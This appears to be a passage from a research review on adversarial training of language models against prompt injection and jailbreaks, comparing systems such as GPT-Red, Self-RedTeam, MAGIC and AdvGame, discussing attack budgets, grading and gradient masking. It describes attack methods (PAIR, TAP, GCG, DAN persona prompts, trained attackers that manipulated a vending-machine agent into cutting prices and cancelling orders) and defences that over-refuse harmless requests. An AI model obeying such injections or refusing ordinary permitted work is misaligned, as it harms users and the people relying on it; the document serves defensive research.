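A stored attack can't be adapted to a new defence, so GPT-5.6's performance against an attacker that can adapt also matters. Wallace and colleagues used a copy of the scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people planted prompt injections for AI agents to find. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors.

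Some of this advantage comes from the software around the attacker. GPT-5.5, which wasn't specially trained as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could query the defender first. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The competition scenarios fixed the attacker's goal and where the injection would go, so they didn't test a part of the work where people may have an advantage.

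Outside the competition, GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then used its attack on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. In a separate test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. These results are good reason to treat GPT-Red as a serious test of a defender.

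When Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attacks succeeded. The success rate had fallen with each model from GPT-5.3 onwards. GPT-Red could query each model and revise its attacks. The models had none of the additional safeguards that protect OpenAI's products, so attacks on the products should succeed less often. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the competition, once the researchers had corrected one grading error. But those people had written their attacks against other models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

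GPT-Red's 84% success rate is a share of scenarios and the 4% rate is an average over attempts, so the difference between them doesn't measure a change in its success rate.

GPT-Red was also at a disadvantage against GPT-5.6. It had trained only against earlier models, while GPT-5.6 had trained on its attacks. GPT-Red's weights stayed fixed during the final test, so it could adapt only through its queries. Wallace and colleagues report no test of an attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's announcement, further self-play has found new threats that can break existing models, and has also improved robustness to them. A newly trained attacker might therefore do considerably better than GPT-Red.

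All this concerns prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, conversations and attacks that use images. The main evidence on jailbreaks comes from much smaller models.

### Four smaller systems on stored jailbreaks

Self-RedTeam, MAGIC, AdvGame and AdvGRPO all train the same defender, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and report results on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, some of which are harmful and some benign.

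| System | Harmful requests that succeeded, before → after | Benign requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, with supervised training | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% → 19.8% | 99.2% → 96.8% |
| AdvGame | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100% → 94.4% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 85.9% → 31.7% | 99.2% → 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 85.9% → 21.2% | 99.2% → 88.8% |

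All the systems made the model safer, but we can't rank them exactly from the table. Every row starts from the same untrained model, yet the measured success rate of attacks against it ranges from about 70% to 86%, partly because the groups used different judges. *Learning to Attack and Defend* copies its figures for AdvGame and Self-RedTeam from the AdvGame paper and lists them alongside its own. On HarmBench, another collection of attacks, the attack success rate against the untrained model is 18.8% in one of these papers and 31.6% in the other.

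The WildJailbreak test was also less familiar to some systems than to others. Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame trained on plainly worded requests from WildJailbreak, which their attackers rewrote. The disguises in the test were new to these defenders, but the underlying requests came from the same dataset as their training requests. AdvGRPO took its harmful requests from AdvBench. This may be one reason its better defender did worse than AdvGame's on WildJailbreak, although both had an attack success rate of 4.7% on HarmBench.

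Self-RedTeam is the only one of the four that rival groups have tested in these papers. Paulus and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both ran the 7-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues had released. On WildJailbreak, they measured attack success rates of 41.1% and 44.2%, which were 41% and 37% lower than the untrained model's. Liu and colleagues had reported a 43% reduction, so this result holds up well. Both rival groups used Self-RedTeam as a baseline to beat, so they had no incentive to overstate its robustness.

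Liu and colleagues trained five models. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 74.2% to 37.2% for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and from 67.5% to 21.4% for a Llama model with 8 billion. The supervised training that restored the quality of the models' answers also made them somewhat less robust. Without it, the Qwen model's rate was 27.2% instead of 37.2%.

Protection can be uneven across other collections of attacks. The DAN prompts, which circulated online, are written to persuade a model to take on a persona without rules. AdvGame reduced their success rate from 36.3% to 10.3% for Qwen, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% for Llama, even though just 6.4% of the attacks in WildJailbreak succeeded against the same Llama model. AdvGRPO's better defender still failed on 24.0% of the DAN prompts. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests that the attacker's narrow range of strategies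 was the cause.

### New attacks on the finished defenders

Three of the groups also ran automated attack methods against their finished models. PAIR uses a language model that revises its prompt after each reply, and TAP explores several revisions at once in a branching search. AutoDAN searches for a readable prompt by optimisation. X-Teaming uses language models to plan and carry out an attack over a whole conversation. The table gives attack success rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training.

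| Attack method | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 30.5% → 18.5% | 44.4% → 25.3% | 45.0% → 7.2% |
| TAP | Not reported | 63.8% → 35.6% | 48.8% → 10.0% |
| GCG | Not reported | 43.9% → 11.3% | 61.6% → 25.3% |
| AutoDAN | 55.5% → 33.6% | 47.8% → 24.4% | Not reported |
| X-Teaming | 88.0% → 80.0% | 94.9% → 85.4% | Not reported |

The training clearly helps against single-message attacks that the defenders hadn't practised with. AdvGame's defender did especially well against PAIR and TAP, which write in ordinary language, like the attacker it trained against. It did worse against GCG, which produces unreadable text, because Paulus and colleagues deliberately left such attacks out of the training and rely on filters to catch them.

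The low success rate that MAGIC reports for GCG gives little evidence of how well the model would resist a stronger attack. In the same test, 13.4% of the harmful requests succeeded without any attack, and adding GCG's strings made them slightly less likely to succeed.

Training on single messages gave little protection against attacks that unfold over a conversation. X-Teaming still succeeded 80% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter model trained with Self-RedTeam and 66% against the 14-billion-parameter one. MAGIC's 85.4% attack success rate allows the attacker ten strategies per request. When each attack prompt is counted separately, the success rate fell from 50.7% to 43.0%, still a small improvement.

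Outside tests of Self-RedTeam also found smaller gains against PAIR. Liu and colleagues originally reported a 39% reduction in PAIR's success rate for the 7-billion-parameter model. Wen and colleagues found a 28% reduction, and Paulus and colleagues found 17%. This suggests that results from adaptive attacks depend more on who runs them than results from stored prompts do. It doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because the groups may have run PAIR with different settings and judges.

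The choice of judge can matter just as much. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard for most of their tests and GPT-4o for the attacks in the table. For HarmBench requests sent without an attack, the untrained model's failure rate was nearly the same under both judges, at 25.0% and 25.6%. After MAGIC's training, the rate was 1.9% under Qwen3Guard and 13.4% under GPT-4o. MAGIC's defender was trained on Qwen3Guard's verdicts, so it may have learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's mistakes.

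That can't be the whole explanation, because Self-RedTeam's defender, which was trained on the verdicts of a different classifier, WildGuard, shows a similar gap (4.7% against 19.4%). The two tests may have used different selections of requests, or the two classifiers may miss some of the same harmful answers. Liu and colleagues have some evidence against overfitting to a single judge. A defender they trained with Qwen3Guard and tested with WildGuard did better on eight of eleven safety measures than the one they trained with WildGuard. But swapping the classifiers wouldn't reveal any harmful answers that both miss.

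None of these tests uses a new attacker trained against the finished defender. The closest is in AdvGame, where Paulus and colleagues let their own attacker make ten attempts at each request. It succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the Qwen model before adversarial training and 11.3% against the defender. But they took the attacker from the same training step as the defender, so the defender had trained against it throughout. Paulus and colleagues say they expected the defender to resist it.

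AdvGRPO's main comparison of defenders uses only stored prompts, although the same project produced an attacker that would have been a much harder test. That attacker, a 14-billion-parameter conversational model trained against GPT-4.1, succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests when attacking three models it had not encountered in training.

New attackers are a particular concern for RETA because its stored attacks come from training against an undefended model. He et al. argue that a defence that looks for suspicious wording will fail once an attacker rewrites the injection, and that the user's task is a better reference because the attacker can't change it. They tested part of this idea by comparing supervised training on attacks with and without reasoning, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks that contain injections. They concluded that the defender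 should justify its actions from the user's task. The experiment supports the reasoning step, but it doesn't test whether an attacker could learn to mislead that reasoning.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) presents another defence, with a test closer to the one the others lack. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate prompt-injection attacker for each target model, and measured its success against undefended and defended versions. The attacker starts with examples of injections written by hand. When it returns to a task, it is also given its best attack so far to improve on. The researchers consider an attacker that has already trained on a task a stronger threat than one that is new to it. Such a test is most demanding when the attacker also trains against the defended version, because it can then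 learn the weaknesses that the defence leaves or creates.

### Does it help if the attacker keeps learning?

Part of the improvement would probably have come from training on any reasonable set of attacks. To find out how much the learning attacker adds, Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5-series defender in three ways. In one, a language model with fixed weights wrote the attacks. In another, the same kind of model could also query the defender and revise its attacks. In the third, the attacker learned through self-play. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and was ultimately the most robust to held-out direct prompt injections. This is the cleanest evidence for self-play in the GPT-Red work, although the paper shows only the curves and doesn't quantify the difference.

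Results for the smaller systems are more mixed. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks, using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and adding supervised training to both. Self-play reduced the attack success rate from 50.5% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak and from 8.4% to 6.4% on HarmBench's disguised requests. On the DAN prompts, the rates were nearly the same, at 10.6% for self-play and 10.4% for the fixed attacks. Without supervised training, self-play used about 50% more training samples and took nearly 50% longer than training on fixed attacks, so some of its advantage may come from the extra training.

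In AdvGame, training against a learning attacker instead of a fixed one roughly halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but hardly changed it on HarmBench (4.7% versus 5.1%). The benefit seems largest on tests where models still have plenty of room to improve.

MAGIC found the opposite. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against a defender trained with a frozen attacker, and 19.8% of the time against the full system, where the attacker also learns. But the first defender was less useful. It answered 91.6% of the disguised benign requests instead of 96.8%, and 81.2% instead of 94.5% of the questions in XSTest, which are harmless but sound dangerous. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was also about ten points lower. The learning attacker therefore seems to have made the defender better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but somewhat less safe.

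Training against a stronger attacker can make the defender refuse more benign requests. When *Learning to Attack and Defend* replaced AdvGRPO's 7-billion-parameter attacker with the 14-billion-parameter one, fewer jailbreaks succeeded, but the defender's refusal rate on disguised benign requests rose from 4.4% to 11.2%. The paper concludes that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender. That's probably right, but some of the improvement may come from refusing more often.

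### The cost in refusals and usefulness

Some real defences come close to refusing everything. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with LLM-LAT, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations. LLM-LAT almost eliminated harmful answers, but it also cut the share of XSTest's harmless questions that a Llama model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. Wen and colleagues found a milder case when they trained a defender without an attacker, using plainly worded harmful requests. Only 12.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests succeeded, but the defender refused half of the benign ones.

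OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 avoided this problem. According to its announcement, general tests and tests for excessive refusals showed that all normal capabilities were unaffected. The company concludes that the model became better at resisting malicious instructions instead of refusing legitimate requests. Neither the announcement nor the paper gives figures to support this.

The claim is plausible for general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in MAGIC, AdvGame and AdvGRPO.

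But exam scores are a poor guide to whether a model has become too cautious, and even tests of refusal can disagree. After AdvGame's training, the Llama model answered 88.0% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 84.4%. However, it answered only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's benign requests, which are worded to look like attacks, down from 98.8%.

The effect on general performance also varies between models trained in the same way. MAGIC barely changed the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but it lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's from 38.1% to 31.0%. Self-RedTeam slightly improved the win rates of all three Qwen models and lowered those of both Llama models by more than three points.

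If an agent like GPT-5.6 were too cautious, it might ignore instructions in a document that the user wants it to follow, rather than openly refuse a request. For example, a user might ask it to work through a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. A model that had learned to ignore every instruction in an email would do well on prompt injection tests but fail at this task. To check OpenAI's claim, outsiders would need to know whether its tests included such requests and how often GPT-5.6 carried them out.

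## What does surviving a limited attack budget prove?

The attackers in all these tests eventually ran out of attempts, computation or time. A low success rate shows that the defender withstood a particular attacker with a particular budget. We can extend that result to a more persistent attacker only if we know how close the first one came to the best possible attack, and we almost never know this for language models.

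### The parts of an attack budget

An evaluation can set a high limit on one part of the attack budget and a low limit on another. Training compute determines how much the attacker learns before it faces the defender. Queries let it test drafts on the defender, while attempts are the attacks that count towards its score. Limits on tokens and turns restrict how long it can reason, how much it can write and whether it can spread an attack over a conversation. Access matters too, because an attacker that sees the defender's weights or token probabilities learns more from each query than one that sees only whether the attack worked.

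GPT-Red's budget is very large in some of these respects. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained the attacker with roughly as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 production model. They call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-Red could control only one message in its final attack in the GPT-5.6 tests. The results therefore provide little evidence about attacks that need several messages, however much training the attacker had.

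*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose attacker has a much smaller budget. The attacker is a language model with no special training and gets six rounds to improve a prompt injection. After each round, it receives only the number of times the injection succeeded.

### Why a failed attack gives only a lower bound

As before, let $A(x)$ be the attacks that the threat model allows in situation $x$, and $L$ the defender's loss. The worst-case loss is

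$$R^*(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a\in A(x)}L(\theta,x,a)\Big].$$

An attacker with budget $B$ draws its attacks from some distribution $\pi_B$, and a test measures the average loss $R_B(\theta)$ under those attacks. An average can't exceed the maximum, so

$$R^*(\theta)=R_B(\theta)+G_B(\theta),\qquad G_B(\theta)\ge 0,$$

where $G_B$ is the attacker's distance from the best attack. If we know that $G_B$ is at most $\gamma$, the worst-case loss is at most $R_B+\gamma$. Without such a limit, a measured success rate of 0.05% is compatible with any worst-case rate from 0.05% to 100%.

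Finding $G_B$ by trying every attack is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{100}$ strings of 20 tokens. So a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if an attack fails, we don't know whether the defender is strong or the attacker is weak.

If the success rate levels off as the budget grows, that level may not be the worst case. The attacker may have stopped finding new attacks, as GPT-5.5 did against the coding agent that GPT-Red kept breaking.

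The lower bound also depends on correct grading. If a grader marks one harmless response in 1,000 as a success, it will report a break in 63% of scenarios after 1,000 attempts, even against a perfect defender. OpenAI expects its jailbreak results to vary more at high attacker budgets because both the model and the grader must then withstand every attempt. At rates as low as 0.05%, a few grading errors could account for much of the result.

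### Two meanings of 0.05%

According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% failure rate on direct injections is an average over all of the attacker's attempts in held-out scenarios. To see what this leaves open, suppose that attempts on scenario $x$ are independent and that each succeeds with probability $p_x$. Let $m$ be the average of $p_x$ over all scenarios, here 0.0005. The expected share of scenarios that fall within $n$ attempts then has a lower and an upper limit:

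$$m\;\le\;1-\mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-p_x)^n\big]\;\le\;1-(1-m)^n.$$

The lower limit holds because more attempts can't make a scenario less likely to fall. The upper limit follows from Jensen's inequality, because $(1-p)^n$ is a convex function of $p$. The share reaches the upper limit when every scenario is equally vulnerable, and the lower one when some scenarios always fall and the rest never do.

| How the weakness is distributed | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
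|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario falls with probability 0.0005 | 0.05% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% of scenarios fall with probability 0.05, the rest never | 0.05% | 0.99% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.05% of scenarios always fall, the rest never | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

All three rows have the same average over attempts, so we can't tell from OpenAI's figure which one applies. In the bottom row, a developer could find and repair the few vulnerable scenarios, but in the top row there is no particular scenario to repair. A persistent attacker there eventually gets through in almost every scenario.

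In practice, vulnerability seems to vary between scenarios. When Wen and colleagues attacked MAGIC's defender over whole conversations, 43.0% of individual attack prompts succeeded. If all requests were equally vulnerable, ten independent attempts at that rate would break more than 99% of them, but ten strategies broke only 85.4%. Ma and colleagues tested a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by PIGuard, a classifier that detects injections, and found that vulnerability varied with how much the user had specified. Attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time overall. The rate was 17.3% when the user had specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to outside content, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

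OpenAI's system card defines the success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the defender. GPT-Red can make many queries in one scenario, so this figure is harder to compare with a success rate per scenario. If GPT-Red averaged 40 queries per scenario and stopped at its first success, 0.05% per query would mean it broke 2% of scenarios. The upper limit in the formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so an attacker that learns from its failures could do better than the top row of the table.

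The results for indirect injections are much less reassuring. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's average attack success rates as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the cheaper Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the cheapest of the three. At Sol's rate, ten independent attempts would break between 3.8% and 32% of scenarios, and a hundred would break up to 98%. The differences between the models are small, but they don't suggest that the most capable model in the family is the hardest to attack.

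### What happens when the attacker gets a larger budget

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, a trained attacker often does much better than fixed attacks. The paper compares two defences that teach a model to treat an attacked prompt like the clean version. Output training teaches the model to reproduce its response to the clean prompt, while activation training teaches it to match its internal activations on the clean prompt just before it starts to respond.

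The prompt-injection attacker trained on about 19,200 attack-response pairs for each defended model. A test example then counted as broken if any of eight attacks worked. The fixed attacks in the next table are standard templates for the same benchmark, and their success rates are averages over attempts.

| Defended model | Fixed attacks, average | Trained attacker, any of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, output training | 2.5% | 94.4% |
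| Qwen3-8B, activation training | 0.7% | 59.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, output training | 27.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, activation training | 39.3% | 37.0% |

Having eight tries explains only a small part of the increase for Qwen. Eight independent attempts would break at most 18% of examples at a success rate of 2.5% per attempt, and at most 5.5% at a rate of 0.7%. The trained attacker found weaknesses that the fixed attacks had missed.

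For GPT-OSS, output training did better against fixed attacks, but activation training did better against the trained attacker. This can happen because each measured attack success rate is only a lower bound on the worst-case rate, so a defence with the lower measured rate may still have the higher worst-case rate.

The last row also shows that the trained attacker was not the strongest available. With eight tries, it broke slightly fewer examples than the average fixed template did with one. The two tests used different numbers of examples, so the gap may be due to chance. But an attacker that tried all the templates would break at least as many examples as the average template, and probably more.

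A likely reason is that the researchers chose the training budget based on when the attacker's reward levelled off against undefended models. A defended model may take longer to break, so the attacker's training against one could have ended too early.

The study's jailbreak attackers had an even smaller budget. They trained on 15 harmful requests in three passes, with eight parallel five-round sessions per request in each pass. That makes about 1,800 attack-response pairs for each defended model, under 1% of the 256,000 queries that GCG needs for one suffix. The researchers first tried training on 100 requests, but found this less efficient and got worse results.

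In the final test, each attacker had 40 attempts per request. Attackers succeeded on all 100 requests against the undefended Qwen3-8B, on 30 after output training and on none after activation training. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 4% for that last result. The interval reflects chance in the selection of requests, but not attacks that the attacker might have learned with more training. This is still a strong result for activation training, since the same budget was enough to break the undefended model on every request.

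#### AutoDojo's six rounds

AutoDojo shows how much an attacker can do without training. It starts with injections from existing attacks and ranks them by success. In each round, an optimiser model (Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main tests) reads the ranking, tries to identify the type of defence and writes one new injection. The benchmark inserts this injection into content that the agent would read for several different user requests, such as a hotel review, and counts how often the agent carries out the attacker's task. If 20 requests led to the same review, six rounds would take 120 runs of the agent.

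That was enough to change the results for several defences on the GPT-4o-mini agent. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but AutoDojo raised the attack success rate to 28.0%. The rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter, which removes suspected injections from the data, and from 2.6% to 6.4% for DRIFT, which restricts the actions an agent can take.

Ma and colleagues also compared AutoDojo with four earlier adaptive attacks, giving each the same number of runs against the target. AutoDojo had the highest success rate against every defence except DRIFT, although it tied with another attack on one of them. Against PIGuard, for example, it reached 28.0%, compared with 18.1% for the best of the others.

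But the budgets matched only in the number of target runs. Two of the competing methods, RLHammer and PISmith, train their attackers by reinforcement learning, which normally takes far more than six rounds' worth of experience. Ma and colleagues present AutoDojo as an alternative that needs fewer resources than that kind of training. The comparison also leaves out the computation used by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and AutoDojo starts from injections produced by two of the competing methods, including RLHammer. The comparison is good evidence that AutoDojo finds attacks quickly, but it doesn't show whether PISmith would still be behind after its usual training.

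AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed attacks, mainly against weak defences, because its final injection had to differ from all the ones it started with. A developer who wants the best estimate of the worst case should therefore use the highest success rate from any valid attack, since averaging in a weaker attacker's results would make the defence look better.

A few defences can limit the worst case without relying on evidence from failed attacks. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from and block certain actions when it came from an untrusted source. If their rules are correct, rewording an injection doesn't help, however many versions the attacker tries. The protection depends on the rules covering the dangerous actions. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it reduced the agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks more than any other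 defence.

#### Scaling up the search

Wallace and colleagues measured the advantage of sequential queries with an attacker that had no special training, so their result shows the value of querying rather than of GPT-Red's training. In a separate test on the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, and it also tended to make more queries. A query limit therefore restricts a trained attacker less than an untrained one.

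For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years. This makes it less likely that easy universal jailbreaks remain, but we can't infer from the hours how many harder ones the search missed.

More computation for red teaming hasn't improved every kind of robustness either. OpenAI tests jailbreaks with attackers that adapt during a conversation, and measures the model's robustness at different attacker budgets. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on this test. OpenAI calls the results directional because it is still changing the test, but they contrast with the large gains on prompt injection, where GPT-Red had much more training.

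None of this gives a general rule for how much computation a defender needs to keep up with an attacker. Wallace and colleagues report that successive models became more robust as their attackers' training compute grew, but the models' general capabilities were improving too.

### A defender with limited effort

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, put the limit on the defender instead. Their attacker has a harmful aim $i$ and disguises it with a combination $s$ of $k$ "skills", such as role-play, metaphor or a rare language. The defender divides a total effort $c$ among all pairs of aims and combinations. If it spends $r_{i,t}$ on combination $t$, its probability of stopping combination $s$ is

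$$a_{i,s}=\min\Big\{1,\;\sum_t T_{t\to s}\,r_{i,t}\Big\},$$

where $T_{t\to s}$ measures how far effort spent on $t$ also protects against $s$. The attacker knows these probabilities and always picks the combination that the defender is least likely to stop.

The main result assumes no transfer, so protecting against one combination does nothing for the others. Because the attacker picks the weakest point, the defender has to spread its effort for a given aim evenly over all $N$ combinations. Each then gets at most $c/N$. With $p(i)$ as the probability that the attacker has aim $i$, its success rate at equilibrium is

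$$J^*=1-\frac{c}{N}\max_i p(i).$$

Suppose there are ten skills, one possible aim and nine units of effort. If the attacker uses one skill at a time, $N=10$ and it succeeds 10% of the time. With pairs of skills there are 45 combinations and it succeeds 80% of the time, and with triples there are 120 and it succeeds 92.5% of the time. The attacker gains new combinations much faster than the defender can cover them. (With a fixed list of ten skills this stops at five per attack, after which the number of combinations falls again.)

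Under the formula, when there are several aims, the defender also does best to put all its effort into the most common one and leave the others unprotected, because an extra unit of effort always helps most there. A developer worried about rare but catastrophic requests would not want to defend a model this way.

The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption of no transfer. With ten equally likely aims, pairs of skills and the same nine units of effort, the attacker succeeds 98% of the time if there is no transfer. If effort on one combination protected equally well against all the others with the same aim, nine units would fully cover nine of the ten aims, and the attacker would succeed 10% of the time however many combinations it had. Adversarial training is meant to produce this kind of transfer. The results for the smaller systems suggest that transfer is substantial between different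 single-message attacks but weak from single messages to conversations.

Wu and colleagues tested a practical version of their attacker on GPT-3.5, with filters on both prompts and responses. With a choice of two skills, 20% of attempts passed the filters and produced useful help. This rose to 31% with five skills, 45% with ten, and 50% when the attacker combined the ten skills in pairs. These results fit the prediction that variety helps the attacker. But if protection fell in proportion to the number of combinations, going from ten single skills to 45 pairs would have raised the success rate from 45% to about 88%. The test is imperfect because the defender didn't redistribute its effort and the attacker may have missed the weakest combination. Still, the small increase is what we would expect if some protection carries over.

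The model also favors the attacker by assuming that finding the weakest combination takes no queries and that a disguise never makes the response less useful. Wu and colleagues relax the second assumption in an extended version, where adding skills can make the response less helpful to the attacker.

They also propose that the defender pretend to comply while giving a harmless, useless answer. If the attacker mistakes this for a weak point and concentrates on it, the defender knows where to put its effort. In the theory, this removes $N$ from the formula and lowers the success rate in the last example from 98% to 10%, the same as with full transfer. It works only as long as the attacker can't recognise a useless answer, and someone trying to redirect a payment can do so by checking whether the money arrived.

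### Is it worth making attacks more expensive?

A defence can be useful even if a determined attacker would eventually break it, because it can require more attempts than many attackers are willing to make. Cutting the success rate of each attempt from 5% to 0.05% raises the average number of attempts needed from 20 to 2,000.

Repeated attempts also give the developer more chances to notice. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure gets the attacker banned with probability $d$. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

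$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

With $d=1\%$, this is 84% when $p=5\%$ and about 5% when $p=0.05\%$. In the second case, neither the model nor the monitoring is close to perfect, but together they stop most attackers. OpenAI makes a similar argument for GPT-5.6. The model's safeguards aim to make misuse harder at scale, and OpenAI argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, with barriers at each one.

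These arguments are weaker when an attacker can search for attacks in private. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the vending-machine agent before it attacked the real one, so a ban after failed attempts would have done little to stop it. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also test attacks on it without the developer knowing.

An attacker may also be able to use attacks that someone else has already found. Ma and colleagues have released a library of injections that AutoDojo optimised against particular models and defences, which helps developers test their systems but also saves an attacker the search. An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak for many requests, and it might get past several of OpenAI's barriers at once. Finding attacks will probably take even less effort as language models improve, because a stronger model can replace AutoDojo's optimiser without any other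 changes.

Forcing an attacker to make more attempts per success therefore protects best when the defender can see the attempts and each success is useful only once. It protects least against an injection on a popular web page, where every agent that reads the page gives the attacker another attempt with no extra effort. If 10,000 agents read the page and the average success rate is 3.77%, the attacker can expect 377 successes. That total depends only on the average success rate over attempts, not on whether the weakness is spread evenly or concentrated in a few scenarios.

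## How can training hide weaknesses from the attacker instead of removing them?

An attacker can fail because it runs out of budget or because training has made the information that guides its search less useful. In the second case, successful attacks still exist, but the attacker can no longer use that information to find them. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers, where the information was the defender's gradient, and called it gradient masking. Attackers that learn from reward don't use that gradient, but they can lose the information that guides their search in another way.

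### Gradient masking in image classifiers

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One such defence replaces a neural network with a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training image. The classifier's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

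"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" showed that an attacker doesn't need the defender's gradients. The attacker sends images to the defender, records the labels it returns, and trains a substitute model on them. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradients to alter images, because many changes that fool one model also fool another. With 800 queries to each classifier, this method fooled those hosted by Amazon and Google on 96% and 89% of the altered images, respectively.

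*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) explains why an attack that uses a substitute model also works on a masked model. Some defences train a network so that its output barely changes close to each training image. The gradient there is near zero and gives the attacker no useful direction, but the boundary where the label changes may be no further away than before. The substitute has not had this training, so its gradient still points towards the boundary.

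Papernot and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on adversarial images with changes of up to 0.15 per pixel. When they attacked it with changes of 0.3, the attack based on the classifier's own gradients succeeded 10% of the time and the attack based on a substitute model's gradients succeeded 39% of the time, so the attacker with full access to the classifier did worse. When the training also used changes of 0.3, both rates were close to 1%.

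Masking can also come from the design of a defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three forms of this and developed an attack for each.

| Form | Cause | How the attack gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step in the defence has no gradient or a wrong one, for example because it rounds pixel values | Run the defence unchanged, but use a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient |
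| Random gradients | The defence randomly changes the image or the network, so the gradient from one run may not suit the next | Average the gradient over many runs |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | The defence feeds its output back in many times, like an extremely deep network | Search over a different variable, chosen so that the repeated step has no effect |

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. Mądry's adversarial training, one of the two exceptions, kept 47% accuracy under the paper's attacks and showed no sign of obfuscated gradients.

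*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a more recent defence with a loss surface so spiky that ordinary gradient attacks were unlikely to succeed. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, call masking and obfuscation the most common reasons for incorrect claims of robustness.

### How a gradient vanishes

A gradient can vanish even when every step of the calculation is smooth. Suppose a network chooses between two labels, and let the margin $m$ be its score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is then $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the size of its gradient with respect to the margin is

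$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\right|=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

This factor is 0.5 at a margin of zero, about 0.000045 at a margin of 10, and about $1.7\times10^{-48}$ at a margin of 110. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the last value as zero. Each pixel's gradient is this factor multiplied by the pixel's effect on the margin, so it is zero too.

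PGD still works with a gradient of 0.000045, because it uses only the gradient's sign at each pixel and moves the pixel a fixed distance. If the gradient is exactly zero, it has no sign, so PGD leaves the picture unchanged.

A successful attack may still exist. Suppose a picture has a margin of 1.1, and a permitted change would lower it to −0.2, so that the network assigns the wrong label. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 changes these margins to 110 and −20. Every picture keeps its label and the same change still causes the error, but PGD can no longer take its first step. An attacker can avoid this problem by reducing the margin directly, because the margin's gradient doesn't contain the factor that vanished.

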